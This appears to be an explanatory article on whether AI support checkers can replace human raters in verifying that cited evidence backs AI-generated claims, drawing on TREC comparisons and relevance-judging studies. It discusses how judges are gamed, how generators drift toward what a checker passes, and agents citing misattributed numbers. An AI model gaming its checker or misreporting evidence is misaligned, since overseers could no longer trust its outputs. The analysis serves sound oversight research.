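# Whether automatic support checkers can replace human evidence checking in AI oversight

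## What it means to check whether evidence supports a claim

Many AI systems now attach evidence to what they write, such as a link, a document reference, or a quoted passage. Someone still has to check that the evidence supports the statement. People can do this by comparing each statement with its source, but the work is slow, and developers increasingly use a second AI model instead. Researchers disagree about whether that model can replace people when the system being checked is highly capable. Some would replace human checkers, some would keep human judgment as the standard, and some would have people review only the cases where the model is unsure.

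A *claim* is one statement in an AI system's output that someone can check against evidence. The *generator* is the AI system that writes the claims and cites the evidence. The cited evidence *supports* a claim if its own content establishes the claim. A *support checker*, or checker, is a model that reads a claim and its cited evidence and returns a verdict on whether the evidence supports the claim. A *human rater* is a person who gives the same kind of verdict from the same two texts.

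An outsider often has little to go on beyond a claim and the evidence offered for it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 runnable systems that carry out scientific research and found that 83% release their code, but only 38% release the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

### Support and truth

A quotation can be genuine, and the claim it is cited for can be true, without the quotation supporting the claim. For example, George Harrison was 25 when his first solo album came out, since he was born on 25 February 1943 and the album appeared in November 1968. A generator might back this claim with a sentence copied exactly from an encyclopedia: "His debut solo album was 'Wonderwall Music', released in November 1968." This sentence does not support the claim on its own, because a reader who did not already know Harrison's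 date of birth could not work out his age from it. Adding a line that gives his date of birth would supply the missing support.

The example adapts one from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021), which proposed a standard called "attributable to identified sources". A statement *s*, read at a time *t*, is attributable to a set of passages *P* if a generic hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". The time matters because a phrase like "over 15 years ago" means something different each year. A fragment of conversation such as "he was 25 years old" can't be tested alone, so the standard applies to a full paraphrase that restores the name and the album. Human raters first judged whether they could understand the output without seeing the source. They then saw the source and judged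 whether it supported *all* of the information in the output. Output failed if it was misleadingly worded, lacked important context or changed a small detail.

The standard deliberately leaves out the quality of the source, so a faithful report of a bad source passes. *CryptoAnalystBench* (Eswaran, Golev and colleagues, 2026) accordingly splits the verification of a long answer into three questions: whether its claims carry citations, whether the cited evidence supports them, and whether the generator chose the right source among several that may conflict. Checking that a reference exists is a further task, which *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) distinguishes from checking that a genuine passage supports the claim attached to it.

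The "generic hearer" is not a specific person either. Rashkin and colleagues describe a hard case on which raters with different background knowledge could disagree. A passage gives running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three named films, and the claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The total is correct, but the rater has to add up the times and know that those three films make up the trilogy.

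A yes-or-no test also doesn't distinguish a claim with one unsupported detail from a claim with no support at all, so many evaluations use three levels. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) defines *full support* as a passage that backs everything in the sentence, *partial support* as one that backs some of it, and *no support* as one that is irrelevant and backs none of it. A sentence without a citation automatically gets "no support". *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) keeps the scale and gives examples. In these, a passage on college scholarships, racial integration and the business of sport gives no support to a sentence about COVID-19 disrupting training. It gives partial support to a sentence saying that Jackie Robinson's breaking of racial barriers still resonates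 and that inequality remains a critical concern. The scale has no obvious place for a passage that contradicts the claim, and some researchers add a fourth verdict for it.

Results can depend heavily on whether partial support counts. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked fourteen models 222 questions about clinical guidelines and told them to attach a verbatim quotation to every claim. Claude Opus 5 did so for 98.0% of its claims. An automatic checker rated 97.7% of its claims as at least partially supported by their quotations, and 37.1% as fully supported. In a typical failure, the model advised low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy to lower the risk of preeclampsia, but the quotation covered only the drug, the dose and the purpose, not the week. When Zhang and colleagues had a model search the same guideline sections for the missing evidence,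 the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%. Most of the shortfall came from incomplete quotations, and much less from claims that the guidelines did not support.

### How a checker reaches a verdict

Some of the work of checking evidence needs no judgment. Software can split an answer into sentences, pair each claim with its citation, and compare strings to determine whether a quotation is verbatim. The checker's own task begins once the claim and the evidence have been paired.

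One kind of checker is an entailment classifier. Developers train it on pairs of texts labeled by whether the first text entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. To check a claim, the classifier takes the evidence as the first text and the claim as the second, and computes a probability for each label. For the short Harrison quotation, the right label is "neither". The classifier receives no instructions, so what it classifies as support depends entirely on the labels in its training data.

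The other common kind of checker is a general language model with a prompt. Thakur and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o one sentence and one cited passage at a time. In the prompt, they warned that fluent text may hide slight inaccuracies, suggested the "according to the citation" test, and asked for one of the three labels without an explanation. Zhang and colleagues showed their checker only the question, the claim and its quotations, and took the majority of three sampled verdicts. A prompted model can also produce a score. Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024), in *JuStRank*, asked a model a yes-or-no question and divided the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", so probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 give a score of 0.75. If the checker is well calibrated, it is right three times in four when it gives that score. Any plan to send only uncertain cases to people depends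 on this calibration.

A language model trained on text that gives Harrison's age may pass the claim on that basis, even if the quotation doesn't support it. People can make the same mistake. Thakur and colleagues suspected that some human raters had marked "full support" from memory when the passage offered none. Checkers also differ in strictness. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), one human rater labelled 102 claims, and GPT-5.2 flagged 12 that the rater considered supported, while Grok 4.1 Fast tended to be lenient.

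### Three uses of a verdict

People can use verdicts to score a whole system, to reward a generator during training, or to decide whether someone may rely on a particular answer. The same mistake has different consequences in each use.

Scoring is the most forgiving. Let *p* be the share of a system's claims that really have support, *a* the share of supported claims that the checker wrongly rejects (false alarms), and *b* the share of unsupported claims that it wrongly passes (false passes). The checker then reports a pass rate of

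$$q = p(1-a) + (1-p)b = b + (1-a-b)\,p.$$

If *a* and *b* are the same for every system and add up to less than 1, a higher true rate *p* always gives a higher measured rate *q*, so the systems stay in the same order. With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.4, systems with true rates of 90% and 70% have measured rates of 85% and 75%. Both measured rates are wrong, and the gap between them is half the true gap, but the better system still scores higher.

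*LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) shows that constant behaviour by the judging model is enough to recover a ranking when there are two levels of support, but not when there are three or more. Suppose full support counts as 1, partial support as 0.5 and no support as 0, and a checker marks every "partial" as "full". System A has 60% full and 40% none, for a true score of 0.60. System B has 20% full, 60% partial and 20% none, for a true score of 0.50. The checker gives A 0.60 and B 0.80, so it ranks B above A, the reverse of the true order.

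When a checker is used to reward a generator in training, the generator shifts towards whatever the checker passes. Any type of unsupported claim that the checker misses will therefore tend to become more common, and an error rate measured before training will no longer describe the new outputs. Dietz makes a similar argument about search and question-answering systems in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*. As developers build judging models into their products, outputs drift towards what the judge recognises, and the judge's past agreement with people is no longer good evidence that it is reliable. False alarms also do damage in training, because they would teach a generator to avoid claims that take a step of inference and to stay close to the wording of its sources.

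A system's good average performance on other answers does not help someone who has to decide whether to rely on a single answer. Eswaran and colleagues give the example of an analyst system that misstates how much money a financial protocol holds, which leads an investor to misjudge the risk.

In this kind of oversight, passing an unsupported claim is a worse error than flagging a supported one, because a passed claim normally gets no second look, while a flagged claim goes to a person who can clear it. Accuracy scores hide this difference. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 claims, 50 of them unsupported, and a checker catches 40 of the 50 but wrongly flags 95 supported claims. It makes 105 errors, so its accuracy is 89.5%. A checker that passes everything makes only 50 errors and scores 95%, but it is useless because it catches no unsupported claims. False alarms still matter, because 95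 of the first checker's 135 flags are wrong, and a rater who sees that many may start approving flagged claims without checking them.

### Agreement on claims and agreement on rankings

Researchers usually evaluate a checker by comparing it with human raters. *Item-level agreement* is how often the checker and the raters give the same verdict on a claim. *System-level agreement* is how closely their rankings of AI systems match.

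Raw item-level agreement flatters a checker when most claims have support, as the checker that passes everything makes plain. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed share of matching verdicts and $p_e$ the share that chance would produce given how often each side uses each label, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Take 100 invented claims:

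| | Checker: supported | Checker: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Rater: supported | 70 | 5 |
| Rater: unsupported | 15 | 10 |

The rater and the checker agree on 80 of the 100 claims, so $p_o$ = 0.80. The rater labels 75% of the claims "supported" and the checker labels 85%, so $p_e$ = 0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.675, and κ = 0.125 / 0.325, or about 0.38. Kappa does not distinguish the two kinds of error. If the 5 and the 15 in the table were swapped, κ would still be 0.38, but the checker would pass 5 of 15 unsupported claims instead of 15 of 25. Assessing false passes therefore requires the table as well as κ.

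Kendall's tau measures agreement between rankings. It looks at every pair of systems and counts the pairs that both rankings put in the same order (*C*) and in opposite orders (*D*). For *n* systems without ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Kendall's τ ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. If human raters order four systems A, B, C, D and the checker orders them A, C, B, D, five of the six pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, so τ = (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

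A checker can have a high τ and a low κ. Suppose three systems have true support rates of 90%, 70% and 50%, and a checker gets 30% of verdicts wrong at random, on supported and unsupported claims alike. Its expected pass rates are 66%, 58% and 50%. With enough claims per system, the checker ranks the systems perfectly (τ = 1), but κ over all the claims is only about 0.36.

Real data show the same split between agreement on single items and agreement on system rankings. On citation support, Thakur and colleagues found that GPT-4o matched the human verdict on 56% of the sentences that people judged from scratch, while its ranking of whole systems had a tau above 0.79 with the human ranking. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five models re-judge 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers after people had voted on which answer was better. This task involved no evidence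 to check, but the statistics work the same way. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a kappa of 0.27 with the human votes and a tau of 0.89, which means it ordered 34 of the 36 pairs of systems as people did.

Averaging does not always help much, though. In the same experiment, GPT-6 Luna had a kappa of 0.05 and a tau of 0.17. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic scores for research reports with experts' preferences and found a tau of 0.40 across systems, modestly higher than the 0.25 on individual reports.

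Whether averaging helps depends on how the errors are distributed across systems. Gera and colleagues point out that a judge with few errors overall can still misrank a system if those errors favour it. For example, a checker might judge every claim from nine systems correctly but pass every claim from a tenth. If all ten systems make the same number of claims, and the tenth truly ranks last because 40% of its claims lack support, the checker ranks it first despite being right on 96% of all claims. Kendall's tau between the checker's ranking and the true one is then 0.6.

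## The case for letting checkers replace human raters

People who favour replacement argue that human raters make many mistakes too, that a checker costs far less, and that it can read every citation in an answer, whereas people have time for only a few. Their main evidence on citation support comes from Thakur and colleagues, who compared GPT-4o with human raters on almost 11,000 judgments and concluded that models "can be a reliable alternative for support assessment".

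### Cost and coverage

Skilled raters are expensive. Hwang and colleagues paid experts about $31 an hour to compare research reports written by AI systems. Comparing three reports took 45 to 50 minutes, so each comparison cost about $25. When the task was to check citations, the experts checked only five to eight central claims that they picked from each report. *Metric Match* (2026) reports that labelling by oncologists can cost up to $500 an hour.

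Models cost even less than crowd workers. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) estimates the cost of a related task, judging whether explanations of how images persuade people are well grounded. Three crowd workers paid $12 an hour and spending a minute each would cost $0.60 per explanation, about 35 times as much as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which cost $0.017 and took about two seconds. The estimate leaves out recruitment and training. It also depends heavily on the assumption that each worker needs only a minute, which is short for anyone who has to read a long source.

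How much checkers can cover may matter more than their price. AI research agents now write reports that draw on hundreds of web sources, according to *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), and few people would read every source. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (Zhang, Smucker and Clarke, 2026) describes an evaluation of systems that help readers judge news articles. Human assessors had the budget to compare 12,733 of 87,320 pairs of questions. GPT-OSS 120B, a downloadable OpenAI model, compared 77,880 pairs and graded 780 reports in about 13 hours on one graphics processor. That work didn't involve checking citations, but citation checkers are fast too. The tool in *RefVerifier* (2026) checks a scientific manuscript's claims against its references. It took a median of 11 minutes per manuscript, and the median manuscript had about 60 claims.

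A checker that reads every claim can find more problems than a more accurate human rater who reads only a sample. Suppose a report contains 200 claims, 10 of them unsupported, and a rater who never makes a mistake has time to check 20. On average, the rater will find one of the 10. A checker that reads all 200 and catches 60% of the unsupported claims will find six. So a checker can be worth using even if people are more accurate on every claim they read. But if the checker also wrongly rejects 10% of the 190 supported claims, someone has to separate the 6 real problems from 19 false alarms.

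False alarms limit where a checker saves money, as *HALLMARK* (2026) shows for a simpler task, checking entries in a reference list. A language model costs cents per entry, about a hundred times as much as rule-based software. Letting the model use tools multiplies its cost by two to five without a proportional gain in accuracy. *HALLMARK* concludes that model checking is worth the cost mainly when many entries are bad or when people review the flags afterwards. More expensive models did not reliably raise fewer false alarms. Claude Opus 4.7 cost the most per entry and had a middling false-alarm rate, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was among the cheapest and had the second-lowest rate.

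### How often human raters are wrong

The low cost of checkers would matter less if people were far more accurate. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) tested the accuracy of human labels in four public datasets. People had labelled whether one text was factually consistent with another, a task close to checking support. The researchers took 160 examples from each dataset and had four models, including GPT-4, label them again. Where the models' combined verdict differed from the published label, two of the researchers judged the example without seeing either label. They found errors in 6% to 21% of the published labels, depending on the dataset. When the models were more than 95% confident that a label was wrong, it was wrong more than two-thirds of the time. GPT-4's accuracy was 73% against the published labels and 83% against the corrected ones.

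Nahum and colleagues also hired crowd workers with only light screening, and rejected 49% of the submitted work, often because the workers had pasted in text instead of explaining their answers. Even in the accepted work, workers agreed with each other at close to chance level, with a kappa of 0.07. Many of the workers' errors were false passes. Among the examples that all three workers called consistent, 38% were inconsistent according to both the published and the corrected labels.

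More careful people also overlook problems. The two researchers agreed on 76% of the disputed examples before discussing them and 93% afterwards. Of the labels they changed, 69% went from "consistent" to "inconsistent" because one researcher had noticed a problem that the other had missed. Screening raters in advance does not guarantee good work either. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) re-examined 108 errors that crowd workers had marked in automatically generated texts and found that the quality of the annotations was uneven, even though the workers had passed a qualification test.

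These results show that human labels contain many errors, but the design of the main experiment favours the models. Nahum and colleagues rechecked a published label only when the models disagreed with it. Corrections could therefore only move labels towards the models' combined verdict, so they could raise the measured accuracy of that verdict but not lower it. Any example that both the original raters and the models got wrong stayed wrong in the corrected data.

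### The TREC 2024 comparison

TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, evaluates search technology every year. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) trains and supplies its human raters. In 2024, research groups entered systems that answered questions from Bing's search logs and cited passages from a collection of about 114 million. In April 2025, Thakur and colleagues published their comparison of human and automatic support judgments, which covered 45 submissions on 36 topics. Systems could cite up to 20 passages per sentence, but because of the limited budget, the raters and GPT-4o each judged only the first.

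On 22 of the topics, raters judged 6,742 pairs of a sentence and a passage from scratch. On the other 14, they were shown GPT-4o's label for each of the 4,165 pairs they judged.

The 56% agreement between GPT-4o and the raters working from scratch corresponds to a kappa of about 0.33. The labels break down as follows, in percentages of all pairs:

| | GPT-4o: full | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: none | Total |
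|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters: full | 30.4 | 8.9 | 1.5 | 40.8 |
| Raters: partial | 9.8 | 11.9 | 2.8 | 24.5 |
| Raters: none | 5.9 | 15.1 | 13.7 | 34.7 |
| Total | 46.1 | 35.9 | 18.0 | 100 |

GPT-4o gave a higher label than the raters for 31% of the pairs and a lower one for 13%. It labelled 18% of the pairs as having no support, compared with 35% for the raters. Of the pairs that the raters labelled as having no support, GPT-4o labelled about 60% as having at least some. If the raters were right, GPT-4o more often made the more dangerous error, passing claims that lack support.

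GPT-4o did much better at ranking systems. Thakur and colleagues gave full support a score of 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. A system's weighted precision is its average score per judged citation, and its weighted recall is its average per sentence, with uncited sentences counting as 0. The tau between GPT-4o's ranking and the human one was above 0.79 on both measures, so at most roughly one pair of systems in ten was ranked in the opposite order. Someone who only wants to know which systems cite well would have learned much the same from GPT-4o as from the human raters.

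Agreement was higher when raters could see GPT-4o's label, at 72% with a kappa of about 0.57. Thakur and colleagues take this as a promising sign for automatic judging, but the raters may have stayed close to the label because they saw it first. The biggest change fits that explanation. Pairs that GPT-4o marked "partial" and the raters marked "none" fell from 15.1% of the total to about 8.5%, and a suggestion could easily sway raters in these borderline cases. However, the raters still changed "full" to "none" for 6.3% of the pairs, slightly more than the 5.9% on which raters working from scratch had disagreed in the same way. The two conditions also used different topics, so some of the difference may come from easier material. In any case, agreement from people who have seen a checker's answer is weak evidence that the checker is right.

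### The second look at 537 disagreements

A disagreement between GPT-4o and a human rater does not show which one was wrong, so Thakur and colleagues had another person judge a sample of 537 disagreements from scratch, about 15 per topic. When the original rater had also worked from scratch, this independent judge agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the rater 31% of the time. When the original rater had seen GPT-4o's label, the figures were 52% and 37%. In the remaining cases the judge chose the third label, so if the judge was right, both earlier labels were wrong.

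Thakur and colleagues also examined the errors. Raters often missed support in the middle or at the end of a passage. One rater chose "no support" for a sentence saying that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the cited passage gave both ages. Raters also sometimes saw support that wasn't there, perhaps because they relied on memory. One rated a sentence about Swift dating Harry Styles soon after a breakup as fully supported, although the passage did not back it up. GPT-4o judged both sentences correctly.

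GPT-4o made different mistakes. It confused related terms, such as police and security specialists. It sometimes ignored the end of a sentence and rated the whole sentence fully supported when the passage supported only the beginning. It also rated sentences partially supported when the passage shared their theme but backed none of their content. All of these mistakes can lead to false passes, but GPT-4o was also sometimes too strict. For example, it rated a sentence about Taylor Swift dating Taylor Lautner when she was 20 and he was 17 as only partially supported, even though the passage gave both ages.

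This is good evidence that the original raters were not a reliable standard. If the independent judge was always right, and GPT-4o and the raters were right whenever they agreed, then GPT-4o was correct on about 78% of the from-scratch pairs and the raters on about 70%. Under those assumptions, replacing the raters with GPT-4o would have improved the labels.

Both assumptions are doubtful. The independent judge was one person, who labeled 50% of the disputed pairs as fully supported, whereas GPT-4o most often chose "partial" and the original raters most often chose "none". Since GPT-4o gave the higher label in about 70% of all disagreements in the from-scratch condition, a generous judge would tend to side with it whether or not it was right. The judge's generosity may have been correct, given how often raters overlooked text that was there, but one extra reader can't settle this. Several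 readers who discussed their differences, as the two researchers did in Nahum and colleagues' experiment, would have been more convincing.

The other assumption matters more for oversight. Nobody rechecked the pairs on which GPT-4o and the raters had agreed, a limitation shared by a Google DeepMind experiment on automatic fact-checking. GPT-4o and the raters agreed on full or partial support in 42% of the from-scratch pairs. Both would have missed any unsupported claims among those pairs, and a sample containing only disagreements could not reveal them. The sampling also explains why the kappas in this part of the study look so bad for the raters. In the from-scratch condition, the independent judge's kappa was −0.03 with the original raters and 0.29 with GPT-4o. When GPT-4o and the raters disagree on every pair in the sample, a judge who agrees with one label must reject the other, so these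 values are not comparable with a kappa over all pairs.

Thakur and colleagues also gave the 537 pairs to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with the prompt they had used for GPT-4o. Its kappa with GPT-4o was 0.60 in the from-scratch condition, and its kappa with the original raters was −0.20. They count this in favour of automatic judging, but it's weaker evidence than the human re-reading. Both models labelled about half the pairs "partial support", while the independent person labelled half "full support". Two models that are given the same prompt and both use the middle label frequently will often agree, whether or not they are accurate. Researchers need correct labels and a measure of how often the models make the same errors to tell whether the agreement comes from accuracy or from shared habits.

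### TREC 2025 and the systems behind the average

TREC repeated the exercise in 2025 with harder questions. Systems received several-sentence descriptions of an information need instead of short queries, and answered in up to 400 words. Upadhyay and colleagues report support scores from both NIST's assessors and GPT-OSS 120B for 17 of these descriptions. As in 2024, the scores cover only one cited document per sentence.

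Upadhyay and colleagues found high agreement between GPT-OSS 120B and human raters on the ranking of systems. They called the model "a reliable surrogate for manual evaluation at the run level", where a run is one system's set of answers. Their published weighted-precision scores for more than fifty systems give a tau of about 0.8, similar to the year before. This supports using checkers instead of human raters to rank systems, since the result held with a different model, new questions and mostly new systems. Researchers still dispute whether models should take over the related task of judging which documents are relevant to a query.

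The scores themselves were much less similar. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-OSS 120B rated almost every system higher than the assessors did, by about 0.14 on average. With a minimum standard of 0.5, about twenty systems would have passed on the assessors' scores and about forty on the model's.

The increase also varied between systems. The assessors gave two of the systems nearly equal weighted precision, 0.51 and 0.49. GPT-OSS 120B gave them 0.57 and 0.80, which lifted the second from around twentieth place to sixth. Either the model was more lenient with that system's sentences, or the two systems had very different mixes of full, partial and no support. A tau of 0.8 across more than fifty systems leaves room for large disagreements like this one, which matter a lot to someone choosing between two systems. The scores don't show which ratings were right, because the assessors may again have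 overlooked support.

### Comparisons with newer checkers

GPT-4o and GPT-OSS 120B are now old, and several comparisons of newer models with human raters look more favourable to replacement. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, two people labelled the same 49 claims and agreed on 88% of them. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with one of them on 90% of a larger sample and with the other on 95% of a separate one. GPT-5.2 agreed with them on 82% and 94%, respectively. In their study of clinical guidelines, Zhang and colleagues had two people label 70 claims with their quotations. The checker's kappa was 0.86 with one annotator and 0.81 with the other, compared with 0.85 between the two annotators. For Chinese legal citations, *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) reports an average kappa of 0.82 between a model and an expert across judgments of whether a source exists, is represented faithfully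 in the report, and applies.

On these figures, a good checker agrees with a person about as well as another person does. This is a sensible test for replacement, because a checker can't match two raters who disagree with each other. The test is incomplete, though, because the direction of the errors also matters.

Checkers are stricter than human raters in some studies and more lenient in others. In Zhang and colleagues' sample, the checker was stricter than the annotator in every disagreement. GPT-6 Astra was also strict in the work on persuasive images. It rejected 33 explanations that most raters accepted and accepted only 9 that most raters rejected, so people had accepted 96% of what it passed. Hwang and colleagues' judging model was more lenient. It agreed with human researchers on whether citations fully supported a claim in 69% of cases, and in 85% of the disagreements it passed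 a claim that the researchers did not. A developer needs to measure a new checker's false passes on the task at hand and can't assume it will be strict because another one was.

The most worrying recent result comes from a strong model. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined papers written by AI agents that had run their own experiments, and tested whether each number came from the experiment the paper described. People labelled 211 numerical claims and found that 53 could not be traced to the right result. In 47 of the 53, the number appeared in the agent's files but belonged to something else. For instance, one paper gave 0.9992 as the fidelity of its proposed method, but the figure came from a run of the baseline.

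Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same instructions, context and three best-matching file entries that the people had seen. The model accepted about 95% of the traceable claims, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 untraceable ones (36%), and all 19 used real numbers taken from the wrong place. It agreed with the people on about 87% of the claims, so raw agreement alone would have made it look safe. Its kappa on whether a claim was traceable was 0.64, compared with 0.96 between two human annotators on a subset of 48 claims.

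Someone who favours replacement could fairly answer that the human figure makes the annotators look more consistent than they were. The kappa was 0.83 before the first annotator revised four labels to fit the written rules. When the same annotator relabelled 20 earlier claims without seeing the first answers, the kappa between the two rounds was only 0.69, close to Opus 5.5's figure. But every change in the second round was from a more favourable label to "wrong source", so the first annotator had also been passing misattributed numbers. Some of the claims labelled as traceable may therefore be unsupported, and Opus 5.5, which accepted nearly all of those, may have passed more than 19 unsupported claims.

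## The case for keeping human judgment as the standard

Every comparison described so far scores a checker by how closely it matches people. This is the main argument for researchers who want to keep human judgment as the standard. A checker's verdict is a prediction of what a careful reader would decide, so testing it requires comparing it with what a careful reader does decide. However good a checker's record is, it can't confirm its own accuracy on new outputs.

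The fullest version of this argument comes from research on search engines, where the task is to judge whether a document is *relevant*, meaning that it helps the person who typed the query. A passage can be highly relevant to a question and still fail to support the sentence that cites it, so parts of the argument may not hold for citations.

### The dispute over relevance

In *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues had GPT-3.5 re-judge 10,828 question-passage pairs from TREC's 2021 evaluation, at about one cent each. With grades reduced to "relevant" and "not relevant", the model's kappa with TREC's human assessors was 0.26, against 0.52 in an earlier comparison of two sets of human judgments. The search-system rankings based on the model's and the assessors' judgments were much closer, with a tau of 0.86 on one common measure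 and the same system first in both. Faggioli and colleagues still advised against replacing people, and most of them thought models should assist human assessors instead.

Their main objection was that "LLMs are not people". Search engines exist to help people, so the quality of a result depends on whether people find it useful. They also considered the reply that it doesn't matter who made a judgment if nobody can tell a model's judgments from a person's. People disagree about relevance too, and their disagreements rarely change which system scores best, but this holds only when the disagreements have no systematic cause. A model that consistently prefers a certain kind of document will favour the same systems on query after query.

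Another objection was circularity. A model that can judge relevance can also rank documents by relevance. If developers build the judging model into a search engine, the engine will return the documents that the model rates most relevant, and the model will then give the engine a high score, perhaps a perfect one. Faggioli and colleagues considered two replies and found neither convincing. The first was that the judging model might take too much computing power to run inside a search engine, but the engine only needs it for the few documents at the top of the list. The second was that the judging model might use facts that the engine lacks. If people supplied those facts, then people are still essential, and if software collected them, the engine's developers could collect them too.

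In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024) ran a more realistic experiment and reached the opposite conclusion. They used UMBRELA, an open-source tool that prompts GPT-4o to grade passages from 0 to 3, to evaluate 77 runs that 19 teams submitted to TREC 2024. NIST's assessors judged 27 of the queries without help from a model. The queries were new, so GPT-4o is unlikely to have seen human judgments of them in training. The ranking of runs based on UMBRELA's judgments and the ranking based on the assessors' judgments had a tau of 0.89, and Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA's judgments "can replace fully manual judgments to accurately capture run-level effectiveness".

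The researchers also tried two mixed procedures. In both, UMBRELA first discarded the passages it graded as irrelevant, and assessors judged the rest, either with or without seeing its grades. Neither procedure seemed to bring the rankings closer together, so paying assessors had no obvious benefit. However, the assessors were stricter than UMBRELA. Of about 330 passages per query, they graded 172 as irrelevant on average, compared with 108 for UMBRELA. GPT-4o was similarly lenient when it judged citation support that year.

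In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, Clarke and Dietz (2024) reanalysed the same data and confirmed the high overall correlation, but disputed that it justified replacing human assessors. Weak systems are easy to tell from strong ones, which raises tau. Among the assessors' top 20 systems, tau was only 0.51, so UMBRELA and the assessors ordered about a quarter of the pairs differently. The assessors ranked UMBRELA's top system fifth, and UMBRELA ranked theirs sixth. Agreement on the top systems matters because researchers usually have to show that a new method beats the best existing ones.

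Some of this drop would happen with any judge. The best systems have similar scores, so small errors in either set of judgments change their order, and Clarke and Dietz acknowledge that 27 queries leave room for statistical noise. Two independent panels of people would probably also agree less about the top 20 systems than about all of them. Without figures for such panels, it is hard to know how much of the disagreement the model causes.

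A deliberate attempt to game the judge provides clearer evidence. Clarke's team at the University of Waterloo entered a run built around model judgments. They pooled the top 20 documents from each of 15 preliminary runs, had GPT-4o grade them, and then had a model compare the best ones in pairs. The run came 5th in the automatic ranking and 28th in the human one. The team didn't need UMBRELA's exact prompt to exploit it. However, when they re-sorted a baseline run by a model's grades, it rose from 9th to 4th place with the human assessors as well as from 7th to 3rd with UMBRELA.

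Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every system used the evaluator. They re-sorted each system's results by UMBRELA's grades and scored the new lists once with those grades and once with the human grades. The table gives the tau between the automatic and human rankings.

| Systems compared | As submitted | After re-sorting |
|---|---|---|
| All 75 | 0.89 | not given |
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
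| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | not given | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | not given | −0.40 |

Re-sorting did improve the systems, since their human scores rose too, but UMBRELA could no longer measure how good they were. On a scale from 0 to 1, twelve systems scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA's grades but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human grades. Once every list is sorted by the judge's grades, those grades can do little to distinguish the systems.

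The figure of −0.40 for the top five systems is weaker evidence of circularity than the inflated scores and the drop from 0.84 to 0.63 among 60 systems. Five systems form only ten pairs, so −0.40 means the two rankings disagreed on seven pairs and agreed on three. There is also no figure for the top five before re-sorting to compare it with. In the top 20 and top 15, where both figures exist, re-sorting lowered tau by only 0.07.

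The two sets of results are compatible. Upadhyay and colleagues tested a judge on systems that developers had mostly built without it, and it ranked them well. Clarke and Dietz showed what can happen after developers start building with the judge.

### Which parts carry over to support

The claim that only people can set the standard is weaker for support than for relevance. Only the person with a question knows whether a document helped, but support depends less on who is judging. If a rater and a checker disagree about whether a guideline mentions the twelfth week of pregnancy, anyone can settle the matter by looking for the sentence. Rashkin and colleagues defined support by what a generic hearer would affirm, so a single rater's verdict, like a checker's, is only a prediction of what that hearer would affirm.

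Researchers can sometimes set a standard without asking raters. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) describes a test in which researchers change an answer so that it contradicts its source, then ask a model to judge the answer without telling it about the change. They know the right verdict because they introduced the error. But planted errors may differ from those a capable generator makes on its own.

The circularity argument, by contrast, applies fully to support. The checker described earlier wrongly rejects 10% of supported claims and wrongly passes 40% of unsupported ones. Suppose generator A drafts 100 claims, 80 of them supported, and generator B drafts 100, 60 of them supported. The checker passes 80 of A's claims (72 supported and 8 unsupported) and 70 of B's (54 supported and 16 unsupported), so it correctly ranks A above B.

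Now suppose both developers run this checker on their drafts and delete every claim it rejects. The share of supported claims rises from 80% to 90% for A and from 60% to 77% for B, so readers get better answers from both. But if an evaluator then uses the same checker, both systems score 100%. The evaluator can't tell them apart and misses the same unsupported claims that the developers missed.

*Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that circularity affects systems that write answers from retrieved documents as well as those that return lists of search results. Dietz and colleagues modified one answer-writing system, Crucible, to suit a judging model. It could reach near-perfect scores when its developers knew or could predict parts of the evaluation, such as the judge's prompt or the list of facts a good answer should contain. The experiment did not test citation support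 specifically. Dietz and colleagues recommend keeping the details of an evaluation from developers and using several different methods.

### When the checker supplies the reward

Deleting rejected claims does not change the generator. Using the checker's verdicts as a training reward can make the problem worse, because training changes what the generator writes.

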